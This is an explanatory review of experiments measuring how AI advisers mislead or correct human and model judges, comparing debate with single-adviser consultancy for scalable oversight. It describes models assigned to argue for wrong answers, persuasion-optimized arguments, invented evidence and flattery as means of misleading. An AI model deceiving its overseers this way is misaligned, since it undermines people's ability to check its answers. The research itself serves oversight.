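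Suppose that 100 judges hear each adviser argue for right answers and another 100 hear the same adviser argue for wrong ones. In every group, 60 judges start out right. If nobody abandons an answer that the adviser shares, the acceptance rates above imply these counts:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correction | 28 | 35 |
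| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Good advice refused | 12 | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Bad advice resisted | 54 | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Harmful reversal | 6 | 30 |

Without that assumption, more people could have been misled. A's false arguments reduce the number of right answers from 60 to 54. Six judges could have switched from a right answer to a wrong one, or 16 could have done so while 10 others found the argument so poor that they switched to the right answer.

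Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, express these outcomes as two ratios:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the number of corrections divided by the number of cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the number of right answers kept divided by the number of cases in which the first answer was right and the advice was wrong.

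Adviser A's judges score 70% on the first ratio and 90% on the second. Adviser B's judges score 87.5% and 50%. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the AI shares the judge's first answer, because nobody can tell whether the judge relied on the AI. They argue that it matters ethically whether an AI talked someone out of a correct answer or the person would have got it wrong anyway.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. About ten used these ratios, and about ten others used an older convention that looks only at the advice and the final answer. Under that convention, a judge who had a wrong answer before seeing the advice and kept it counts as having "over-relied" on an AI that gave the same answer. Sixteen of the studies reported overall accuracy, which can't show whether people relied on the AI appropriately.

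The ratios also determine accuracy, on the assumption that nobody abandons an answer the adviser shares. If *u* is accuracy without advice and *q* is the share of advice that is right, a formula from Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, becomes

accuracy = *uq* + *u*(1 − *q*) × self-reliance + (1 − *u*)*q* × AI reliance.

The first term covers cases where the judge and adviser are both right from the start. The second covers cases where the judge resists bad advice, and the third covers cases where good advice corrects the judge. For adviser A, the terms are 0.30, 0.27 and 0.14, which add up to the 71% in the first table.

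Reading one ratio without the other can be misleading. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, saw an AI's prediction and could then change their answer. Participants who saw no explanation scored 71.87% on self-reliance and 29.59% on AI reliance. This means they followed contrary advice about 30% of the time when it was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong, so they mostly kept their first answer whatever the AI predicted. These rates imply a sensitivity of only about 0.04, although Schemmer and colleagues took the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice.

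Highlighting the words that influenced the AI's prediction raised AI reliance to 38.87% but hardly changed self-reliance. This implies a sensitivity of about 0.23, which is better but still very low. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets and found somewhat more discernment. People adopted contrary advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, which implies a sensitivity of about 0.43 and a bias of about 0.63 towards rejecting the advice.

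These estimates use only cases of disagreement, so they are not comparable with sensitivities calculated from all cases. Adviser A's judges now have a sensitivity of about 1.81 and a bias of about +0.38. Their bias was negative in the earlier calculation, which made them look ready to accept advice. The sign changes because the new calculation leaves out everyone who already held the adviser's answer, and those people accept it without changing their minds.

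Higher AI reliance is therefore weak evidence of better judgment unless self-reliance does not fall. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised AI reliance and lowered self-reliance, which would also happen if people had only become more willing to accept the AI's advice. A single combined score can make this hard to see. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on whether people followed the AI did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. When most of the advice is right, people can produce such a gain just by accepting more of it.

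### What each failing costs

Guo and colleagues measure how much judges lose by following an adviser too often or too rarely, and how much they lose by following it on the wrong questions. Their framework compares four scores:

- *R*₀ is the better of the scores from always keeping one's own answer and always taking the adviser's.
- *R* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the two answers in each case and makes the best possible use of the available information.
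- *R*ₘ is the score of an ideal decision-maker who must side with the adviser in the same share of disagreements as the real judges do, but picks the best ones.
- *J* is the real judges' score.

The possible gain from combining the judge and the adviser is *R* − *R*₀. The two losses are shares of it:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *J*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

In the invented example, suppose the ideal decision-maker can always tell who is right when judge and adviser disagree. Judge and adviser are wrong together in 20% of cases, so *R* is 80%, while *R*₀ is 60%. A's judges side with the adviser in 34 of every 100 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker who had to side with the adviser equally often would score 77%, and the judges score 71%. Of the possible gain of 20 points from *R*₀ to *R*, their reliance loss is 3 points (15%) and their discrimination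 loss is 6 points (30%).

B's judges side with the adviser in 65 of every 100 disagreements, although the adviser is right in only 40. Even an ideal decision-maker who sided with the adviser that often would accept 25 wrong answers and score 67.5%. The reliance loss is 62.5% and the discrimination loss is 25%. B's judges would gain most from trusting the adviser less often, while A's judges would gain more from better ways to check particular arguments.

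This distinction changed the interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with AI help. Explanations didn't improve the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that people were relying on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions. The estimate relies on an ideal decision-maker who knows the answer in every observed case, which exaggerates what anyone could achieve. The conclusion also held with a more conservative approximation.

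A manipulative system could cause either loss. Flattery or a false air of expertise might lead people to follow it too often, and invented evidence might make its wrong answers look as good as its right ones. But honest systems can cause the same losses.

### Whether confidence fits the facts

Judges are well *calibrated* if their confidence matches their accuracy, so they are right about 80% of the time when they report 80% confidence. To measure calibration error, researchers can group judgments by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by group size. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, the gap was 18 percentage points for the most confident exam votes.

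Misplaced confidence matters because a judge with doubts may ask for help or postpone a decision instead of acting on a mistaken judgment. Some researchers therefore check accuracy after discarding judgments below a chosen level of confidence. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that judges were better calibrated in debate than in consultancy, and that debate produced higher accuracy at every confidence cut-off.

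A judge can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a judge who reports 50% on every question and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but has learned nothing from the adviser.

The simple distance in *D* rewards exaggeration here. Suppose a judge thinks an answer has a 70% chance of being right. The judge should expect a distance of 0.42 when reporting 70%, but only 0.30 when claiming certainty. Squaring the distances, as in the *Brier score*, removes this incentive because the expected penalty is then 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty. Experiments that pay judges according to their stated probabilities should use a squared score or something similar.

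### Choosing a measure

| Question | Measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Did the AI leave judges closer to the reference verdict on average? | Change in distance or accuracy | Depends on how often the AI was right |
| How often do judges accept wrong answers? | False acceptance rate | Includes errors that judges would have made anyway |
| Does the set-up reward honesty? | Truth advantage or agent score difference | Judges may still do worse than they would alone |
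| Can judges tell right answers from wrong ones? | Sensitivity | Assumes equal spread, and varies with the cases counted |
| Are judges too ready to accept? | Response bias | The best threshold depends on how reliable the AI is |
| Whom did the AI correct or mislead? | Corrections and harmful reversals | Requires a first answer from each judge |
| Would it help more to adjust trust or to improve checking? | Reliance and discrimination loss | Requires an estimate of ideal performance |
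| Do judges know when they may be wrong? | Calibration | Says nothing about discernment |

The most direct measure of whether an AI misleads people is the change in their accuracy when it argues falsely, along with the number of harmful reversals. Sensitivity and bias help explain that change. Overall accuracy is more useful for deciding whether to use the AI at all.

Even accuracy under false arguments is an average over judges. The fall from 60% to 54% under adviser A could mean that every judge became slightly more likely to err, or that nine in ten were unaffected and the tenth was wrong every time. These two cases need different precautions, and one answer from each judge isn't enough to tell them apart.

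Some studies break down their results by type of judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports that debate raised accuracy on COVID-19 claims by up to 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7% for sceptical judges who initially misjudged claims. Jones and colleagues found a truth advantage only when participants were very confident in their first answers. An average across all judges would overstate the protection for groups that benefit less.

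Identifying the individuals whom an AI misleads is harder, because each judge answers only a few questions and so individual results vary a lot by chance. Suppose every judge sees 20 wrong answers and has the same 46% chance of accepting each one. About a quarter of the judges will still accept wrong answers at a rate more than 11 percentage points above or below 46%. An experimenter who labeled the judges with the highest rates especially gullible would mostly be selecting unlucky judges, and would need to test them again on new questions to find out.

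## Debate and consultancy when only the advisers have read the source

In most debate experiments, the advisers have read a text that the judge is not allowed to see, so the judge must rely on the advisers' claims and quotations. This setup imitates a future in which AI systems know much more than the people checking them, and researchers can create it without a system that surpasses people.

### The two protocols

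Michael and colleagues ran both protocols with questions about science fiction stories from the hard part of QuALITY. Nineteen people took turns as advisers and judges, twelve of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. A debate went as follows:

1. Two advisers read the story and could go back to it at any time. Chance decided which of them defended the correct answer and which the wrong one.
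2. The judge read the question and both answers, and stated a probability for each.
3. The advisers wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge and the two advisers took turns, and the judge could ask questions. The judge saw the advisers' statements only once both had finished, because dishonest advisers often took longer to write.
4. Each statement could run to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted genuine quotations so that the judge knew they were word for word.
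5. After each round, the judge gave new probabilities and either ended the debate or paid a small penalty to continue.

Judges scored log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* was the probability they gave the correct answer and *t* was the number of times they had continued. Without the penalty for continuing, a judge could have waited until the advisers had quoted the whole story. Advisers scored the logarithm of the judge's final probability for their answer.

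Consultancy followed the same rules but had only one adviser, who could write twice as much so that judges had as much to read per round as in a debate.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as the advisers. Each session had three rounds and at most 900 words, and the judge decided at the end. Software checked every quotation against the story, and judges had instructions to trust only those that matched.

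In both experiments, the check covers only the wording of a quote, so an adviser can still quote a line out of context or leave out the sentence that answers the question.

### Why the lone adviser is wrong half the time

The adviser's side is assigned at random, so the adviser's support for an answer is no evidence that it is right. Judges who always accept or always reject the adviser's answer will be right half the time. Since judges start out knowing nothing about the story, they can do better only by telling good arguments from bad ones. Splitting the results by assigned side gives the false acceptance rate.

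Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. The experimenter tells the consultant to be dishonest, rather than waiting to see whether training for approval makes a model dishonest.

Consultancy also resembles how most people use AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. An ordinary assistant, however, is right more than half the time.

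### The claim that lies are hard to defend

The idea of using debate for AI safety comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed training AI systems to argue against copies of themselves, with a human picking the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

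One of their examples shows how the claim could be true. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can't check the total, but can make Alice also state the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, and Bob points to that half. Alice then has to divide it in the same way. After about twenty divisions, they disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime. Alice loses if she began with a false total, provided Bob always finds a half with a false count.

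In complexity theory terms, a judge with one adviser can settle problems whose answers come with a proof short enough to check (the class NP). With two ideal advisers and enough rounds, the same judge can settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. This class, PSPACE, is believed to be much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues offer these results only as an analogy, since people are not algorithms and real systems don't debate perfectly.

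The honest adviser must also be able to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original framework could require the honest side to do an exponentially large amount of computation. They designed protocols in which a polynomial amount is enough, even against a liar who uses exponentially more. Human debaters ran into a related problem in debates about physics puzzles that Barnes and Christiano organized. A dishonest adviser could build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could confidently identify the faulty step. Michael and colleagues did not find this a significant problem in their debates about stories, where advisers could point to the text.

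Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the digit and took turns revealing pixels to a small neural network, which acted as the judge. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The network identified 59.4% of digits from six randomly chosen pixels. When the two programs chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Its win rate fell to 74.4% when the other program did not have to name its digit at the start.

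The liar could choose pixels selectively but could not fake them. Irving and colleagues consider that restriction essential, because nobody can usefully debate a coin flip if the coin stays hidden. They compared debate only with randomly chosen pixels, so the experiment couldn't show whether a single program choosing the pixels, with no opponent, would have done as well.

### Early null results

The first experiments with QuALITY found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers, using up to three excerpts from the story as support. Then 194 crowd workers chose between two answers, with access to the whole story for only 90 seconds. They did worst with the story alone and best when they also had the excerpts. Adding the written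 arguments did not clearly help.

The writers had worked independently, so their arguments did not respond to each other. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added rebuttals, allowed five minutes per judgment, and kept only the better half of the judges from a pilot. With the story and excerpts, these judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time and abstained about 8% of the time. They were correct 72.8% of the time when they also had the arguments, and 72.2% of the time after reading the rebuttals. The differences were not statistically significant. Rewarding judges for abstaining when they were less than 75% sure didn't reveal a benefit either.

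Both experiments tested whether arguments help people who already have the relevant excerpts and can skim the story. Michael and colleagues suspect that skimming made the arguments less important. They add that their own judges could ask questions, and that their advisers always had to expect another round in which an opponent might expose a lie.

### Skilled and unskilled liars

Michael and colleagues collected 154 debates and 96 consultancies with human advisers, and 87 debates and 76 consultancies with GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, giving the advice. People judged all of them.

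| Judge accuracy | Human advisers | GPT-4 advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 84% | 78% |
| Consultancy, overall | 74% | 80% |
| Consultancy, adviser defending the right answer | about 88% (implied) | 74% |
| Consultancy, adviser defending the wrong answer | 60% | 87% |

With human advisers, the 10-point advantage for debate was narrowly statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The calculation treats the sessions as independent, but the same people judged many of them and some stories were used for several questions. Michael and colleagues also introduced consultancy four months after they began collecting debates, and the participants changed over time. The researchers ran partial checks for these problems.

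Debate's advantage over consultancy is larger when the adviser is dishonest. Dishonest human advisers persuaded the judge in 40% of consultancies but only 16% of debates. Honest advisers did slightly better in consultancies, persuading the judge in about 88% of them (assuming half had an honest adviser), compared with 84% of debates.

The comparison also depends on making advisers lie half the time. If judges kept accepting right and wrong answers at the same rates, a lone adviser who was right about 86% of the time would match debate's average accuracy, but judges would still accept 40% of that adviser's wrong answers.

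Judges in human consultancies were often confident when they were wrong. Their average score was −1.24, while a judge who reported 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1. The penalties for continuing explain most of the difference. But even without those penalties, the judges, who were right 74% of the time, would have scored about the same as if they had always reported 50%, because logarithmic scoring heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The average score in human debates was −0.89.

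Michael and colleagues read the sessions that judges got wrong. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In debate, an opponent can supply that evidence, but in 46% of the mistaken debates the honest adviser had failed to make good use of the story. Judges also ended a quarter of the mistaken debates after one round, before anyone could answer the opening statements. Each protocol had only about 25 mistakes, so these percentages are rough.

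With GPT-4 as the adviser, debate had no detectable advantage over consultancy. In consultancy, judges did better when the model was defending a wrong answer than a right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that catching the model in a clumsy lie gave away its assigned side, whereas judges could never be quite sure that an honest model wasn't hiding something. Signal detection measures fit this explanation. Judges leaned towards rejecting the model's answers (a bias of about +0.24) and towards accepting those of human advisers (about −0.46).

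The GPT-4 results don't show that a lone adviser is safe. Judges accepted just 13% of its wrong answers, but it argued for them poorly. It rarely found new evidence, and 26% of the text it quoted in consultancies repeated earlier quotations, compared with 2% for human advisers. Its developers had trained it to be helpful and honest, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that better prompting might have made it more persuasive. When skilled people argued for wrong answers, judges accepted them three times as often. A low rate with one dishonest adviser is therefore a poor guide to how judges would fare against a more skilled one.

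### More persuasive advisers

Khan and colleagues varied the advisers' skill. A model wrote several candidate arguments, up to 32 in some versions, and a second model picked the one it rated most persuasive. The second model had not read the story, so it could choose only by how convincing an argument would be to a judge who hadn't read it either. Persuasiveness here means how often judges side with an adviser, whether or not the adviser is right.

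As advisers became more persuasive, a model acting as judge became more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy, where it heard from only one adviser. This was because selecting for persuasion helped debaters more when they were defending the right answer, but helped consultants more when they were defending the wrong one. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with RLHF were already good at arguing for right answers and bad at arguing for wrong ones, so they had more room to improve at the latter.

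Debate also improved and consultancy also got worse when skilled human advisers replaced GPT-4. Two quite different ways of raising advisers' skill therefore had the same effect, which is fairly good evidence for the trend within the range tested. The trend could still reverse if advisers discover stronger ways to mislead, and Michael and colleagues warn that their dishonest advisers may have missed the best strategies.

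Khan and colleagues then tested highly persuasive advisers on human judges, who received no feedback during the test.

| Judge accuracy | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Human judges had the most trouble in consultancies where the adviser was wrong. They did clearly better with debate, both when they only read transcripts (*p* = 0.001) and when they could question the advisers (*p* = 0.048). But asking questions did not make them more accurate in debates. This weakens one explanation for why the experiments by Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from debate, which is that their judges couldn't interact with the advisers.

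Some of debate's benefit comes from hearing both sides rather than from hearing them respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares debate with a "double consultancy", in which a model judge reads separate arguments for both answers. On easier questions, accuracy was 73.5% with one adviser, 82.2% with two separate advisers and 82.5% in debate, so nearly all the improvement came from adding the other side. On harder questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%, so hearing the sides respond to each other may matter more when the answer is hard to find.

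The quotations may also help judges more than the arguments built around them. In a test by Khan and colleagues, model judges were most accurate when they saw only quotations, less accurate with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with only arguments. This fits the early finding that crowd workers benefited from excerpts but not from the accompanying prose.

### The pixel game with a lone adviser

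In 2026, researchers returned to the pixel game and added the missing comparison with consultancy. A small neural network had to classify an image after seeing 4 of its 36 squares. In consultancy, a lone adviser could name any class, and chose the class and squares that would get the highest score from the network. In debate, an opponent chose half of the squares and tried to lower that score. The researchers varied how hard the advisers optimized, from picking squares at random to searching every possibility, and recorded how often the adviser named the correct class.

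The first judge was trained only on random squares. As the lone adviser in consultancy optimized harder, the judge's accuracy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points across the six sets of images. In debate at full optimization strength, its accuracy was between 4.0 points lower and 1.8 points higher than with random squares. At that strength, the judge was more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every set.

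However, debate was only slightly better than a much simpler method, averaging the network's guesses over all possible selections of squares. Debate beat that average by at most 2.9 points. The researchers also trained new judges on the squares that advisers chose. When these judges could see the adviser's answer, debate no longer had a meaningful advantage over consultancy. On handwritten digits, consultancy reached 94.4% and the best form of debate reached 94.1%. The opponent seems to have helped the original judge mainly by keeping the adviser away from rare selections that fooled the network.

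No people judged these images. The results show that a lone adviser can become less truthful as it gets better at satisfying a fixed judge, but the size of the drop doesn't apply to human judges, who have different weaknesses. It is also unclear whether debate outperforms consultancy for the reason the theory gives, because much of debate's advantage disappeared once the judge had learned how advisers select evidence.

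### What hiding the source can test

Hiding the source from judges is a good way to test whether advisers can supply missing information. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges saw only 3.5% of the story on average but came within 8.5 percentage points of the estimated maximum accuracy of 92.5%. Someone who can't read a whole source could therefore get most of the benefit of reading it by listening to two informed opponents debate.

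But judges who know nothing about a story have no correct beliefs for an adviser to undermine. Even with dishonest human advisers, the judges were right 60% of the time, compared with the 50% they could expect from guessing without an adviser, presumably because they expected lies and the liars had to reveal some genuine text. These experiments therefore show how often a lie succeeds, but they can hardly show advisers talking people out of something they knew.

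The design also guarantees that some of the evidence is genuine. Khan and colleagues expect that without verified quotations, a dishonest adviser could invent a different version of the story that the judge could not detect. The quotations about open-access journals that Wen and colleagues classify as fabricated would have failed this verification. Many people who ask an AI for advice have no such check or don't use one.

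The advisers' only guaranteed advantage is access to the text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites an earlier objection that this kind of advantage, combined with verified quotations, limits how fully such experiments can test the theory's predictions. A future system might reason better than its overseer about evidence both can see, and quoting that evidence would not remove the system's advantage. Michael and colleagues add that some expertise, such as an experienced specialist's intuition, comes from so many examples that no short quotation could convey it.

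## Debate when judges can see the evidence or already hold a view

A judge looking at a mathematics problem has the same information as the advisers but less skill. The judge can often find the right answer without help, so an adviser can do harm by talking the judge out of it. Similarly, some judges who already hold a view are right to begin with, and an experiment can record whether they still are after hearing from an AI.

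### Debate compared with answering alone

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate and consultancy on nine tasks, with language models in every role. The adviser was Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model, and the judge was either the same model or one of three weaker ones. In three tasks, only the advisers could see the source text. In the other six, which included exam questions, arithmetic, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the advisers saw. As a control, the judge also answered each question with no adviser.

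Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. When the text was hidden, judges also did better with debate than when answering alone, though not better than judges who could read the text. When nothing was hidden, debate gave a small advantage or none over answering alone, even with judges who were weaker than the advisers but fairly capable.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues point out that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, because the lone adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. Suppose a judge gets 80% of questions right alone, 65% after consultancy and 80% after debate. Debate beats consultancy by 15 points without helping the judge. On questions that judges can answer themselves, comparing the two protocols therefore shows little about whether debate helps unless there is also a control condition in which judges answer alone.

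Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also looked at sessions in which the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen. In consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong, so the truth advantage was about zero. With an opponent, the judge followed the adviser slightly less often when it was right and much less often when it was wrong. These sessions are closer to everyday use than sessions with randomly assigned sides, because ordinary assistants mostly argue for answers they have arrived at themselves.

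These models are now several generations old. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also suspected that the judges were at a disadvantage in debates because they had been trained mostly to answer questions directly.

### A critic that may agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, used newer models and dropped the requirement that the two advisers disagree. Their problems came from programming contests, mathematics olympiads and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out the rule behind some coloured grids. Each session had four steps:

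1. A *proposer* wrote a solution.
2. A *critic* studied the solution and decided whether to endorse or reject it, giving reasons.
3. The two exchanged rebuttals.
4. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

In the consultancy version, the proposer explained its solution and there was no critic. The stronger proposers were right between 55% and 78% of the time, so a judge could do fairly well on plain accuracy by approving every solution.

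Elasky and colleagues therefore scored judges by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognizing right solutions and recognizing wrong ones. Julian Michael, the lead author of the human debate experiments described earlier, objected that this score can favour a judge simply for saying yes and no about equally often. In reply, Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results with Youden's *J*, which is the same as the truth advantage, *H* − *F*. They also gave the change in *balanced accuracy*, which is what accuracy would be if half of the solutions were wrong. A one-point change in balanced accuracy equals a two-point change in truth advantage.

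| Subject | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain in accuracy over consultancy (points) | Gain in balanced accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 10.8 | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 1.5 (not significant) | 2.3 (not significant) |
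| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.6 | 14.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.3 (not significant) | 1.1 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.6 (not significant) | −0.7 (not significant) |

The critic helped in five of the eight cases, so the benefit does not depend on the disputed score. The benefit came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, without rejecting more right ones. A critic could point to something specific, such as an input on which a program fails or a square in a grid that breaks the rule.

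Elasky and colleagues conclude that for a critic to help, it must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must be capable enough to check what the critic says. The weakest judges summarized the arguments rather than checking them, and when they did try to check, they made elementary arithmetic mistakes.

Even the more capable judges may have done little checking. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, roughly the share of solutions it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some drop is expected, because the questions a strong critic gets wrong are probably harder. But Elasky and colleagues think much of the benefit comes from the critic's own ability, with the judge "likely just rubber stamping". A judge that follows the critic this closely would probably also follow one that was trying to mislead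 it, though the experiment did not test this. Michael made the related criticism that a debate in which the critic may agree is more like an improved grading procedure than a test against an adversary.

The rebuttals made no clear difference, as the more capable judges did just as well when they saw only the solution and the critic's opening verdict. In mathematics, all three judges scored lower in consultancy when the proposer went on to explain its solution than when they saw the solution alone. For gpt-oss-20B, macro-F1 was 0.750 with the solution alone, 0.682 with the proposer's explanations and 0.746 in debate. Its gain from debate in the table therefore only reverses the harm done by the proposer's explanations.

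### People with opinions about COVID-19

The judges in these experiments were all models, but in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested people who already held views on COVID-19. From 650 survey respondents, they chose 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. One of the claims the judges assessed was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. The reference verdicts came from fact-checkers who had compared the claims with scientific articles.

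OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as the adviser or advisers, and could cite both reliable and unreliable web pages. Judges gave an answer and a confidence rating, had three rounds in which they could ask questions, and then answered again. Each protocol had 448 sessions. The last two rows of the table split the consultancies by assigned side, using Rahman and colleagues' published counts.

| Accuracy before → after | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges | All judges |
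|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 64.2% → 71.1% | 62.0% → 69.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Consultancy | 63.4% → 55.9% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Consultancy, adviser defending the truth | 63% → 86% | 61% → 82% | 62% → 84% |
| Consultancy, adviser defending a falsehood | 64% → 29% | 58% → 47% | 61% → 37% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. The 15.2-point figure mentioned earlier for mainstream judges is the gap between their final accuracy in debate and in consultancy, and about half of it is due to consultancy lowering their accuracy. The corresponding gap among sceptics, 4.7 points, was not statistically significant.

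Consultancy lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points on average, because a gain of 22 points when the adviser defended the truth was offset by a loss of 24 points when it defended a falsehood. Judges switched in half of the 140 consultancies where they started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. They switched in 75% of those where they started with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one. These rates correspond to a sensitivity of about 0.65, so the judges had some ability to tell true arguments from false ones.

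Mainstream judges were easier to mislead. They gave up a right answer in 61% of the consultancies where the adviser argued against it, compared with 39% for sceptics. A general distrust of AI would not fully explain this, since sceptics accepted true advice almost as often as mainstream judges. But with only 34 people in each group, a few unusually credulous or stubborn judges could account for much of the difference. When Rahman and colleagues allowed for repeated answers from the same person, they found no clear evidence that the effect of the protocol depended on prior beliefs (*p* = 0.13).

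For mainstream judges, debate reduced harmful reversals from 22.9% of sessions to 8.6%. It also improved how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Their Brier score, for which lower is better, fell from 0.272 to 0.231 in debate but rose from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancy. Always reporting 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges' score after consultancy.

The comparison between protocols is flawed, however, because the debate judges were more practised and probably better at weighing arguments. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Accuracy before debate was only 1.8 points higher than before consultancy, but accuracy at that stage mainly measures what judges knew about COVID-19. The selection does not affect the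 losses under false advice, which come from comparing answers before and after the same consultancies.

The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* has human judges assess climate change claims as well as COVID-19 claims. It reports that debate's advantage over consultancy with these judges is 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The COVID-19 figure is 10 points, so the climate figure is presumably about 4. An earlier version tested climate claims only with model judges, and that test is hard to interpret because about four in five of the claims were true.

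### One session per person

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Each person took part in only one session. Carro and colleagues chose ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about.

One of these was supersonic flight. Participants first said whether they believed humans had built supersonic aircraft. They then chose between the claim that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market, and the claim that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Anyone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to prefer the second claim, which is false. In the debate condition, participants then read an exchange between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus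 4.5 and answered again. Each copy had three turns of about 100 words.

| | Participants | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

After correction for multiple tests, the change was statistically significant in debate (*p* = .028) but not in consultancy (*p* = 1.0). Consultancy nevertheless raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a larger increase than in debate.

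The debate group started 10 points lower than the other group, and below the 50% expected from guessing. People who score below 50% by guessing tend to score closer to 50% when they guess again, so the debate group might have improved a little without reading anything. Carro and colleagues could have measured this effect with a group that answered twice without an adviser, but they did not include one.

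People who were merely guessing again would change right and wrong answers at the same rate. As the last two columns of the table show, participants changed 35% of their wrong answers after debate but only 11% of their right ones. After consultancy, they changed 41% of their wrong answers and 44% of their right ones. Debate therefore seems to have moved people towards the truth, whereas consultancy changed more minds without clearly moving them towards or away from it.

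The evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker. Final accuracy was 9 points higher after debate, but the groups were small, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from −6 to 24 points. Comparing the two groups' changes in accuracy gives a difference of 19 points, with an interval of about 2 to 36. That comparison assumes the groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, but they differed in several ways. More of the consultancy group held the correct general belief at the start (60%, compared with 51%). People in the consultancy group also earned less per hour on average, and they questioned their adviser in a live chat, while the debate group read a finished transcript.

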